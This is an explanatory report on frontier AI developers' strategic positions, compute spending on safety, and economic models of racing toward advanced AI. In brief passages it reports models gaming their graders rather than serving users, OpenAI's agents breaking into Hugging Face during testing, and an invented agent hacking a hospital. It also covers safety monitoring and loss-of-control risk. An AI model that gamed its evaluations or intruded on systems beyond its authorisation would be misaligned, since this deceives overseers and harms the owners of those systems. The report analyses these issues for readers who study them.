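# How frontier AI developers position themselves, and what keeps those positions viable

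## The companies and the choices they make

Frontier AI developers are the companies whose best models are the most capable in existence or at most a few months behind. In early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify, and Meta claims to. Their products answer questions, write software and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Each company has to decide how close to the frontier to stay, how fast to move, how much effort to put into safety, what to publish and who will fund the work. Smaller or more secretive developers face the same decisions and have made some of them very differently.

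### Making and selling a frontier model

A model starts as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that engineers call parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and code and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). This stage has an exact yardstick. For a text of N tokens, the loss is the average surprise per token:

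L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the model's loss. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reads off a chart from OpenAI that the loss of the company's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its current flagship, and is near 0.73 for an unreleased internal model. Each company measures loss on its own data, so nobody can use it to rank rivals.

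In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A person, a test script or another model grades each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is part of post-training, the work done after pretraining. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis projection that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026. A known weakness of reinforcement learning is that a model can learn to satisfy the grader but miss what the user wanted. The newsletter writer thezvi criticises GPT-6.2 Astra for this in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, though his verdict rests more on impressions and user feedback than on measurement.

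Developers then test the model for skill and for danger. Anthropic had outsiders examine Claude Fable 5.2, its leading public model, before launching it on 9 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists among them the AI Security Institute, a British government body; METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems; and an evaluator named Frontier Design. At release, the developer also decides who can use which version. Anthropic sells a second version of the same underlying model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations it has verified. This version has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

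Most customers send requests to a model over the internet rather than getting a copy of it. They often do this through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and they pay by the token. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At those prices, a customer who sends 10,000 tokens of documents and gets a 2,000-token answer pays 16 cents. Running a trained model for users is called inference, and every request uses computing power that the developer has to supply.

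All these stages need compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them, and they can largely use the same chips. A chip can serve a paying customer, train a model, or help a researcher test whether a model behaves differently when its prompt suggests nobody is watching. Safety research needs chips because studying a large model's behaviour requires running it, and correcting that behaviour usually requires more training. An hour of chip time used for one purpose is unavailable for the others. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes how Google has begun to specialise, with one chip for large-scale training and another for inference. This reduces the competition between training and serving customers, but safety researchers still use both kinds of chip.

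Skilled people are scarce in the same way, and those assigned to safety work cannot also be building the next model. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that in November Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 technical employees out of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference and into alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human intentions) and other safety projects.

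### Five choices

A strategic position is a developer's combined choice on closeness to the frontier, speed, safety effort, openness and source of income.

Closeness is the easiest to measure, though the published scores are less exact than they look. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By Parekh's count, OpenAI has since drawn level. Small differences in score mean little. Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model with nearly the same score.

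Closeness can also be measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of a model whose weights anyone can download and the earlier date when a proprietary model on public sale first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. This measure shows how long ago a proprietary model reached the same score, whereas a developer's lead is the time a rival would still need to catch up. It also leaves out whatever the leaders have built but not released.

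The choice of test also matters. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 points on Artificial Analysis's general index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between.

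Speed is the rate at which a developer trains and releases better models. One crude measure is the number of major releases. The Hindi-language Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) lists 14 for OpenAI, 12 for Anthropic, 11 for Google and 7 for Meta in 2026, up to 18 November. This count gives a small, cheap model the same weight as a flagship. Evidence from inside a company is more informative but much harder to get. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

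Safety effort is the share of compute, staff and time that a company devotes to making models controllable, secure and hard to misuse, plus any sales or lead it gives up to do so. Outsiders mostly have to infer it from what the company does. OpenAI, for instance, sells its GPT-6 Cyber model only to security customers it has approved, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The announcement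 dates from 30 November, so most of this is still a statement of intent.

Openness covers weights, research findings and information about risk, and a company's openness can differ from one model to the next. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the company's two most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, but only subscribers to Muse Code, another Meta product, can use Muse Wonder Full, according to IT之家's *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本，主动记忆与专注能力下放* (2026). Meta has not released the weights of either model, but it has released those of a less capable one, Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, cited security and performance as reasons for generally holding back the most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

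A developer has to satisfy whoever provides its income. In February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking a mass audience with free access and advertising, Anthropic was selling mainly to businesses without advertising, and Elon Musk's xAI had merged into his rocket company SpaceX and could draw on its capital. Several Chinese developers compete on price, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* noted that DeepSeek and MiniMax both cut prices again in October. Income also bears on how close a developer stays to the frontier. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to the company's frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. The figures cover OpenAI's own customers, and OpenAI has an interest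 in the result.

Some very large companies have chosen to stay slightly behind the frontier. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said publicly that they can accept others leading, and both companies are major investors in OpenAI and Anthropic (Siegler, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, August 2026). Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, made the more unusual choice to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. Because it has no product, outsiders have very little to check.

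Positions in early December 2026 (release counts run to 18 November):

| Developer | Closeness to the frontier | Speed | Safety effort | Openness | Source of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ties for first, 174 on Epoch's index | 14 releases in 2026 | Vets buyers of GPT-6 Cyber; paused some model development in August, as Siegler noted | Flagships closed; weights of two smaller models released in 2025 | ChatGPT subscriptions and advertising; business sales |
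| Anthropic | Ties for first, 174 on Epoch's index | 12 releases; next pretraining run put back to January | Embedded evaluators; more than 100 staff moving to safety work | Closed; Mythos for verified organisations only | Mainly businesses and software developers |
| Google | 166 on Epoch's index in October; newer models since | 11 releases | Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry body to test frontier models | Flagships closed; smaller Gemma models open | Advertising and cloud services; sales of Gemini and of its own chips |
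| Meta | Behind Fable 5.2, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Tom's Hardware's account | 7 releases | Withholds its top model's weights, partly for security; refused to sign the EU's AI code | Top model closed, lesser models open | Advertising; API sales |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Among the frontier companies for Axios in February | The fastest path of the three companies Axios compared | Under investigation in February over sexual imagery that Grok, its model, produced | Weights of older Grok models released in 2024 and 2025 | SpaceX's capital; Grok subscriptions |
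| Leading Chinese open-weight developers (Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek) | About three months behind overall, six to seven in cybersecurity | Short of advanced chips; Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases | GLM-5.3 built working browser attacks without human help in an Epoch test | Weights open, though Alibaba keeps its Qwen4-Max closed | Cheap API access |
| Mistral (France) | No better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader | New flagship, Large 4, this autumn | Signed the EU's AI code in 2025 | Competes with open weights | Business customers |
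| Safe Superintelligence | No product to score under its 2024 plan | Capability as fast as possible, provided safety stays ahead (2024 plan) | Treats safety and capability as one research problem (2024 plan) | No release before its goal (2024 plan) | Investors |

Google's score of 166 is for Gemini 4 Argon and comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Google has since released three more models. The evidence on xAI is ten months old, which is a long time in this industry. The safety column is the least useful for comparing companies, because a signature, a vetting scheme and a staff transfer can't be measured on the same scale.

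### Shocks, and a test for real change

A shock is an event that makes a strategic position harder to maintain or impossible. It may be a rival's advance, an accident, or a break with a supplier, a partner or a government. A shock to one company can help another. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai pushed back its planned releases when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asian data centres to Chinese firms. The change made it harder for Z.ai to move quickly and gave its American competitors more time.

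Plenty of dramatic news does not amount to a shock. Losing first place, for example, becomes one only if customers, investors or staff start to leave because of it. Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November, and Google kept releasing models that month.

After a shock, a company may change its position or describe the old one in new words. A reader can tell which by comparing what the company did in five areas before and after the shock.

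- Spending: did the share of compute and money going to safety change, as well as the total?
- Staffing: did people move, and did they stay moved?
- Training plans: did the company cancel, delay or redesign a training run that it would otherwise have carried out?
- Releases: did it withhold a product, or restrict who could buy it?
- Binding rules: did it accept a rule that somebody other than its own management can enforce?

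The next step is to check whether the change lasted after attention moved on. Six months is a reasonable wait, provided a rival has launched something important in the meantime, since a promise is easy to keep until a competitor is gaining from it. The baseline should be what the company had already planned, because a delay that engineers needed anyway is not a concession.

Halden, an invented developer, spends $10 billion a year on compute and gives 4% of it to safety research. In March one of its AI agents breaks into a hospital's network during a test. Its chief executive publishes an essay promising to put safety first. Halden moves 150 engineers to safety work, postpones its next training run by eight weeks and signs a three-year contract that lets an outside auditor block any release.

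By October two rivals have launched new flagships and reporters have stopped calling. Safety research now gets $700 million of compute, up from $400 million, but the total compute budget has grown to $14 billion, so safety's 5% share has barely changed. In July, 120 of the 150 engineers went back to finish a product. The training run began eight weeks late, but Halden used the idle chips for more reinforcement learning on its existing model and still released its next flagship on the date it had originally planned. The auditor has had more effect. In August it blocked a new web-browsing agent, and Halden held the product back for five weeks while a competitor sold one. Halden is therefore funding more safety research and has changed how it releases products, at least while the auditor's contract runs, but it is moving as fast as it was in February.

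## Why competition rewards speed

Halden, the invented developer, finished its year with 5% of its compute in safety research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes the same 5% for real frontier developers and asks why they would put ten times as much into making their models more capable. He argues that a company gains a lot by arriving before its rivals and bears only part of the danger it creates by rushing. Other economists have reached similar conclusions using different methods. But nobody can yet test these economic models on the real industry, and customers and courts already punish some kinds of carelessness.

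### Dividing the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, splits a developer's compute into three shares that add up to one:

i + x + s = 1

Here i is the share for inference, x the share for capability research (training stronger models) and s the share for safety research. His starting values are 45%, 50% and 5%. Doubling the safety share to 10% means taking five percentage points from inference, which serves the customers whose payments fund the company, or from the capability research that keeps it near the frontier.

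Compute is scarce even before any goes to safety research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company lacked enough compute for even its two top product priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He has also suggested that if the leading developers keep improving quickly and at about the same pace, the one with the most compute will win, as Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reported in June 2026. A company that believes this will see any compute it gives to safety research as a loss to its competitive position.

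Figures for real companies are scarce, and they measure different things. SemiAnalysis projected 55% for post-training at OpenAI and Anthropic. That figure includes some safety work but leaves out pretraining, so a 50% share for capability research seems a reasonable guess, and possibly a low one.

The most recent figure for safety compute comes from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, he told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its compute from training to safety work, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The figure covers only the compute that was moved, not what safety work already had. It also includes monitoring, which may stop current agents from breaking into computers but may teach researchers little about making the next model trustworthy.

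OpenAI had given another figure in August, when it said its new monitoring added about 20% in extra compute, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Monitoring takes less than a fifth of the company's compute, because the 20% is added on top of the work being monitored. If a training run needs 100 chip-hours and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes a sixth of the total 120. Anything OpenAI runs without the new monitoring lowers monitoring's share of the company's compute further.

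In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to its superalignment team, which worked on ways to control a superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported the following May that the company never fulfilled the pledge, and sources said managers had turned down the team's requests for compute. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to the magazine's request for comment. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

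The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and the team disbanded soon after Sutskever left, according to OODA Loop. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Much of this comes from unnamed sources and people who left unhappy. Still, the pledge was clearly weak, because OpenAI itself decided every request for compute under it and no outsider could enforce it.

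### Why more rivals can mean less safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in 2016 and showed, in Gan's summary, how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In 2026, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University modelled firms racing to build AGI. Their two main assumptions, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, are that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe development could end in a catastrophe that hurts everyone. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety.

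As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the chance of disaster rises. The intuition is that a firm spends its own resources on caution while all its rivals share the benefit, and a cautious firm in a crowded field has more competitors who might reach AGI first.

The economists also find that firms may keep racing even after the expected value of AGI has become negative. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whether or not it raced. A rival is already racing, with a 10% chance of causing one, so a firm that stays out expects to lose 10. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 12%, but the possibility of winning the prize adds an expected gain of 8, so the firm expects to lose only 4. The firm is better off joining, even though both firms would be better off if neither raced.

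This may explain why some executives warn about catastrophe while spending billions on AI. They may want rules that bind everyone because such rules would relieve the pressure on their own companies, and Bueno de Mesquita points out that they need not be public-spirited to want this. But not every call for regulation is necessarily sincere, since a company that is ahead could also want rules that stop others from catching up.

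Restricting computing power is the most obvious option for governments, but in the model, giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are only a few of them, because they can then fund safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. A government-sponsored project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. However, having fewer, better-funded AI companies would give those companies a great deal of power and could hurt consumers, who usually benefit from competition.

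### A prize and a shared danger

Gan goes further than the Chicago group in trying to quantify the race. His model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up because stronger models help with the research. At full speed, with half of compute going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

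How much would a company delay its arrival by doing less research? Two assumptions decide this. Compute doubles every six months whatever the company does, and research has diminishing returns, so that four times the research compute only doubles the pace. With these numbers, the arrival time T in months depends on the research share x as follows:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.50 / x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If a company halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the square root is √2, or 1.414, and the last bracket is 1.828. Their product is 2.586, so the right-hand side is 3.586. That equals 2 to the power 1.842, so the time is 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months. Halving research therefore delays the company by only about four months, because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

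Delay matters because it affects the risk of catastrophe, which in the model means a loss of control over AI, or a comparable failure, that wipes out what every company has at stake. Some of the risk comes from having a dangerous AI system in use, and it builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both risks, and the knowledge accumulates. A year of it at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Slowing down therefore gives researchers more time to learn before each step, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to dangerous systems already in use.

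In the baseline, learning has the larger effect. Racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and at that speed one more month of delay by the whole industry would lower it to about 73%. The month would reduce cumulative hazard, H, by 0.083, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Two forces keep companies from delaying.

One problem is what Gan calls the hazard externality. If one of three companies slows down alone, it reduces the industry's danger by only a third as much as all three would together. Its rivals share that benefit, but only the company that slowed down is disadvantaged by arriving late.

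The other force is the contest for a commercial prize, which in the baseline makes up half of the industry's final value. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A company a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third when all three are level. The companies are spending heavily on speed to take this prize from one another, though nobody's odds would change if they all arrived a month earlier.

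Put together, these forces set a hurdle, which is the cut in cumulative hazard that a company demands before it accepts another month of delay:

- Under a common rule: r = 0.25% a month
- When racing: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month

N is the number of companies (three), r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest (0.075) and π is the prize's share of industry value (one half). A common rule is a single research share for all companies, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. To accept a month's delay, a racing company would require 33 times as much added safety as the industry would if it decided jointly. The common rule still does not account for the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the companies.

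| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

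The 69-month result assumes that companies keep building data centres very quickly for almost six years while using almost none of them for research. A company that doubles its compute every six months has about 2,900 times its original compute after 69 months, and 0.06% of that is more than everything it started with. The version with at most 12 months' delay relies on less extreme assumptions and still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points.

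More spending on safety does not remove the incentive to race. In Gan's model, when every company must put 25% of its compute into safety, racing companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Greater safety makes each month of delay less valuable, so the companies use some of the safety gain to go faster. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk falls to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to leave the pace unchanged.

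One company's restraint does help. If one of the three drops to 0.06% research on its own, its rivals slow from 50% research to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point cut would be large for a single company to bring about, and it is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. But the company finishes after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, which leaves it with roughly a 1% chance at the prize under the model's contest formula. A milder cut, to 10% research, lowers the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

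In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, as UChicago News describes it, competitors should slow down when one company credibly commits to caution, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough, and otherwise speed up. His baseline prize is exactly at the threshold between the two responses, so a small act of restraint by one company doesn't change what the others do. According to Newsroom America, Chen said that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier and that it wanted to set a norm for the industry. That position makes sense under either model if the company thinks its rivals would keep going.

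Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, research would fall to 0.06%, the same level as under the common rule. All the companies would work from one shared frontier, so research would no longer give any of them an advantage. Each company's research would also move every company's arrival date and the shared danger together, so each would weigh the two as the industry as a whole would. Real companies fall well short of full, immediate publication. A finding published three months late gives its discoverer a three-month head start, and research kept private brings back the incentive to race. Publication also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

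### Where the numbers come from, and where they fail

The 18 months, the 75% and the assumption of three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put exactly 50% of their compute into research. None of these figures is a forecast. The model calculates how strong the contest would have to be if companies behave as he assumes, so it can't show that a commercial contest makes real companies hurry.

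The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that he attributes to the contest also depends on which cause he removes first. If he removes the contest first, 91% of the gap disappears. If he removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. Neither figure is the true share, because the two forces multiply each other, and the average is 65%. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average drops to 44% and the hazard externality becomes the bigger cause.

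For some inputs the calibration breaks down altogether:

- Short takeoffs: below about 13 months, no contest strength makes companies settle on 50% research. The AI Futures Project's own published median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the failure covers a good part of the range that forecasters take seriously. If the contest keeps its original strength, companies facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race at the 95% limit.
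- Low danger: below a full-speed probability of about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality already push companies past 50%, and the contest has nothing left to explain. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than theirs because it assumes a full-speed takeoff, which is fair, but it leaves readers to choose the number that matters most.
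- Ineffective delay: the fit also fails if a 12-month pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable models around, as opposed to training new ones. If safety research produced no useful knowledge at all, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

The model also leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff. A company that puts 95% of its compute into research and 5% into safety has none left for customers, so a real company would struggle to pay for its chips. The model finds that companies that share a danger and compete for a prize move faster than they would jointly choose to. I would trust the direction of that result much more than any number in the table.

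### Races in the laboratory

Experiments can at least test whether people in a race behave as such models predict. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built a simple two-player game for this purpose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which both men co-wrote, describes the human study and a repeat of the game with language models.

Two players act as companies. In each round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and also pays more in that round. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and players who tie split it. A winner, but not a loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk of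 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

The rules imply these average earnings for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
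| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival. If both play Safe, neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both play Unsafe, even though at 90% their payoff is about a ninth of what they would get if both played Safe. The paper's evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, fits this pattern. At 10%, the most common strategy is to play Unsafe every time. At 60%, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it is to start with Safe and then copy.

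People did not follow the prediction so closely. Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison between the two higher risk levels and found no clear difference. Exploring the data further, they found that later Unsafe choices correlated with the rival's previous move, with being ahead or behind, and with the player's own first move. This suggests that a race's early rounds shape the later ones, but the researchers found these patterns after the fact, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

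Pham and colleagues tested seven language models in races of two to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they used 41 short questions to check whether each model understood the game. Even models that were good at reciting the rules sometimes lost track of the score or miscalculated the expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or just changing how it had to label its answers, could change its later moves. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded very differently to their rivals, and adding players did not steadily raise or lower those rates. The team calls its findings exploratory and limits them to the models, prompts and settings it tested.

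These results neither confirm nor refute the economists' account, because a setback in the game hurts only the winner. The hazard externality arises when one company's accident ruins everyone, and no player in the experiment could be hurt by a rival's recklessness in that way. The language-model results are also a poor guide to what executives would do, since a model that can't keep track of the score may choose Unsafe by mistake.

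### Customers, courts and insurers

In real markets, competition can reward care when accidents harm a company's customers. A business whose AI agent deletes its records can switch to another supplier and sue the first one. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) agrees that competition can have this effect for small risks and for accidents involving a company's product, where market pressure works alongside legal liability.

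He expects companies to face much less discipline over catastrophes that hit people who never bought anything from them. These people have no business to take elsewhere, and if they sue, a company can't pay out more than it has, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm with its next model. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on a precaution, even one worth $10 billion to the world.

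Disasters are rare, and Trout argues that young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate those they have never experienced. A developer that caused a disaster would also bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. And accidents can happen before there is a product for customers to reject, as when OpenAI's experimental models caused the Hugging Face break-in during testing.

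Insurance could narrow the gap. An insurer that must pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the company, charge it more for taking risks and refuse cover if it ignores safety standards. But an insured company may take less care because somebody else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout thinks the benefits could outweigh this if governments required a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. He would bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. He doesn't expect such an arrangement to emerge unless the law requires it. He works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.

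Even an enormous potential loss may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players competing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. A catastrophe costs both players the same, whoever causes it, so that cost cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't hold the players back, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy a system at an expected loss.

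This stark result depends heavily on its assumptions. In Gan's model, a company that slows down does reduce the danger somewhat, so the harm doesn't cancel out completely. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that high risk rules out perpetual racing between two firms. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose work Tan discusses, find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that they model players who haven't started racing, while his players must decide what to do when a rival is already accelerating.

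Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make a developer that causes harm privately liable for the combined loss of both players. He concedes that no court could enforce this after an existential disaster, but argues that it would still deter developers beforehand, since they can't know whether a failure would be survivable. But a judgment-proof company could never pay that much, so the threat loses much of its force even for disasters well short of extinction. The second remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is less bad. This weakens the reason to hurry without depending on anyone's ability to pay damages, but the likely winner would have to agree to it while it still expected to win.

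## The argument for building at the frontier to make AI safer

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone makes everyone safer but gives up nearly all its chance of winning. Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could do better by keeping up with the leaders and changing the leaders' behavior. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the company calling this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-minded developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

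The case has two parts. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the first, that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. The second is the race to the top, Anthropic's name for competition in which companies copy one another's safety practices. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes this as showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition for staff, customers and good press push rivals to match them. He stresses that it doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

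Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk.
3. A developer needs a model near the best to have this influence.
4. Rivals copy its good practices.
5. Its presence speeds up the field, but this does less harm than its influence does good.
6. It stays careful as it grows.

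The claim about total risk depends on the other five, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

### Would somebody else build it?

In 2026, it looks likely that Anthropic's rivals would continue developing frontier AI if Anthropic closed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the American frontier developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

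The premise that powerful AI will arrive regardless was weaker when Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. By Anthropic's own account, members of the founding team had worked out scaling laws in 2019, showing that models improve predictably with more size and data, and the team then led the effort to train GPT-3. So the people who expected powerful AI to arrive regardless had done a good deal to bring it closer. They may still be right about today's industry, but their history suggests that the arrival of powerful AI depends partly on what a fairly small number of people choose to do.

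### Does influence require a frontier model?

Anthropic's research reasons for building frontier models are fairly concrete. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the proof will probably have to come from the models themselves.

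Amodei has since weakened part of this case himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, Anthropic's early years at the frontier taught it less about the worst dangers than the 2023 argument implied, and were valuable mainly because the company was already there when models became worth studying.

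The research argument can also justify almost any spending on capability. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's safety plans, treats a shortage of compute, a failed pretraining run and a missed technical breakthrough as threats to the company's safety work. That may be true, but a company that reasons this way will rarely find a safety reason to turn down a capability project. Outside evaluators such as METR can now study frontier models without building them, although they need a developer's permission and usually can't retrain the model to test a fix.

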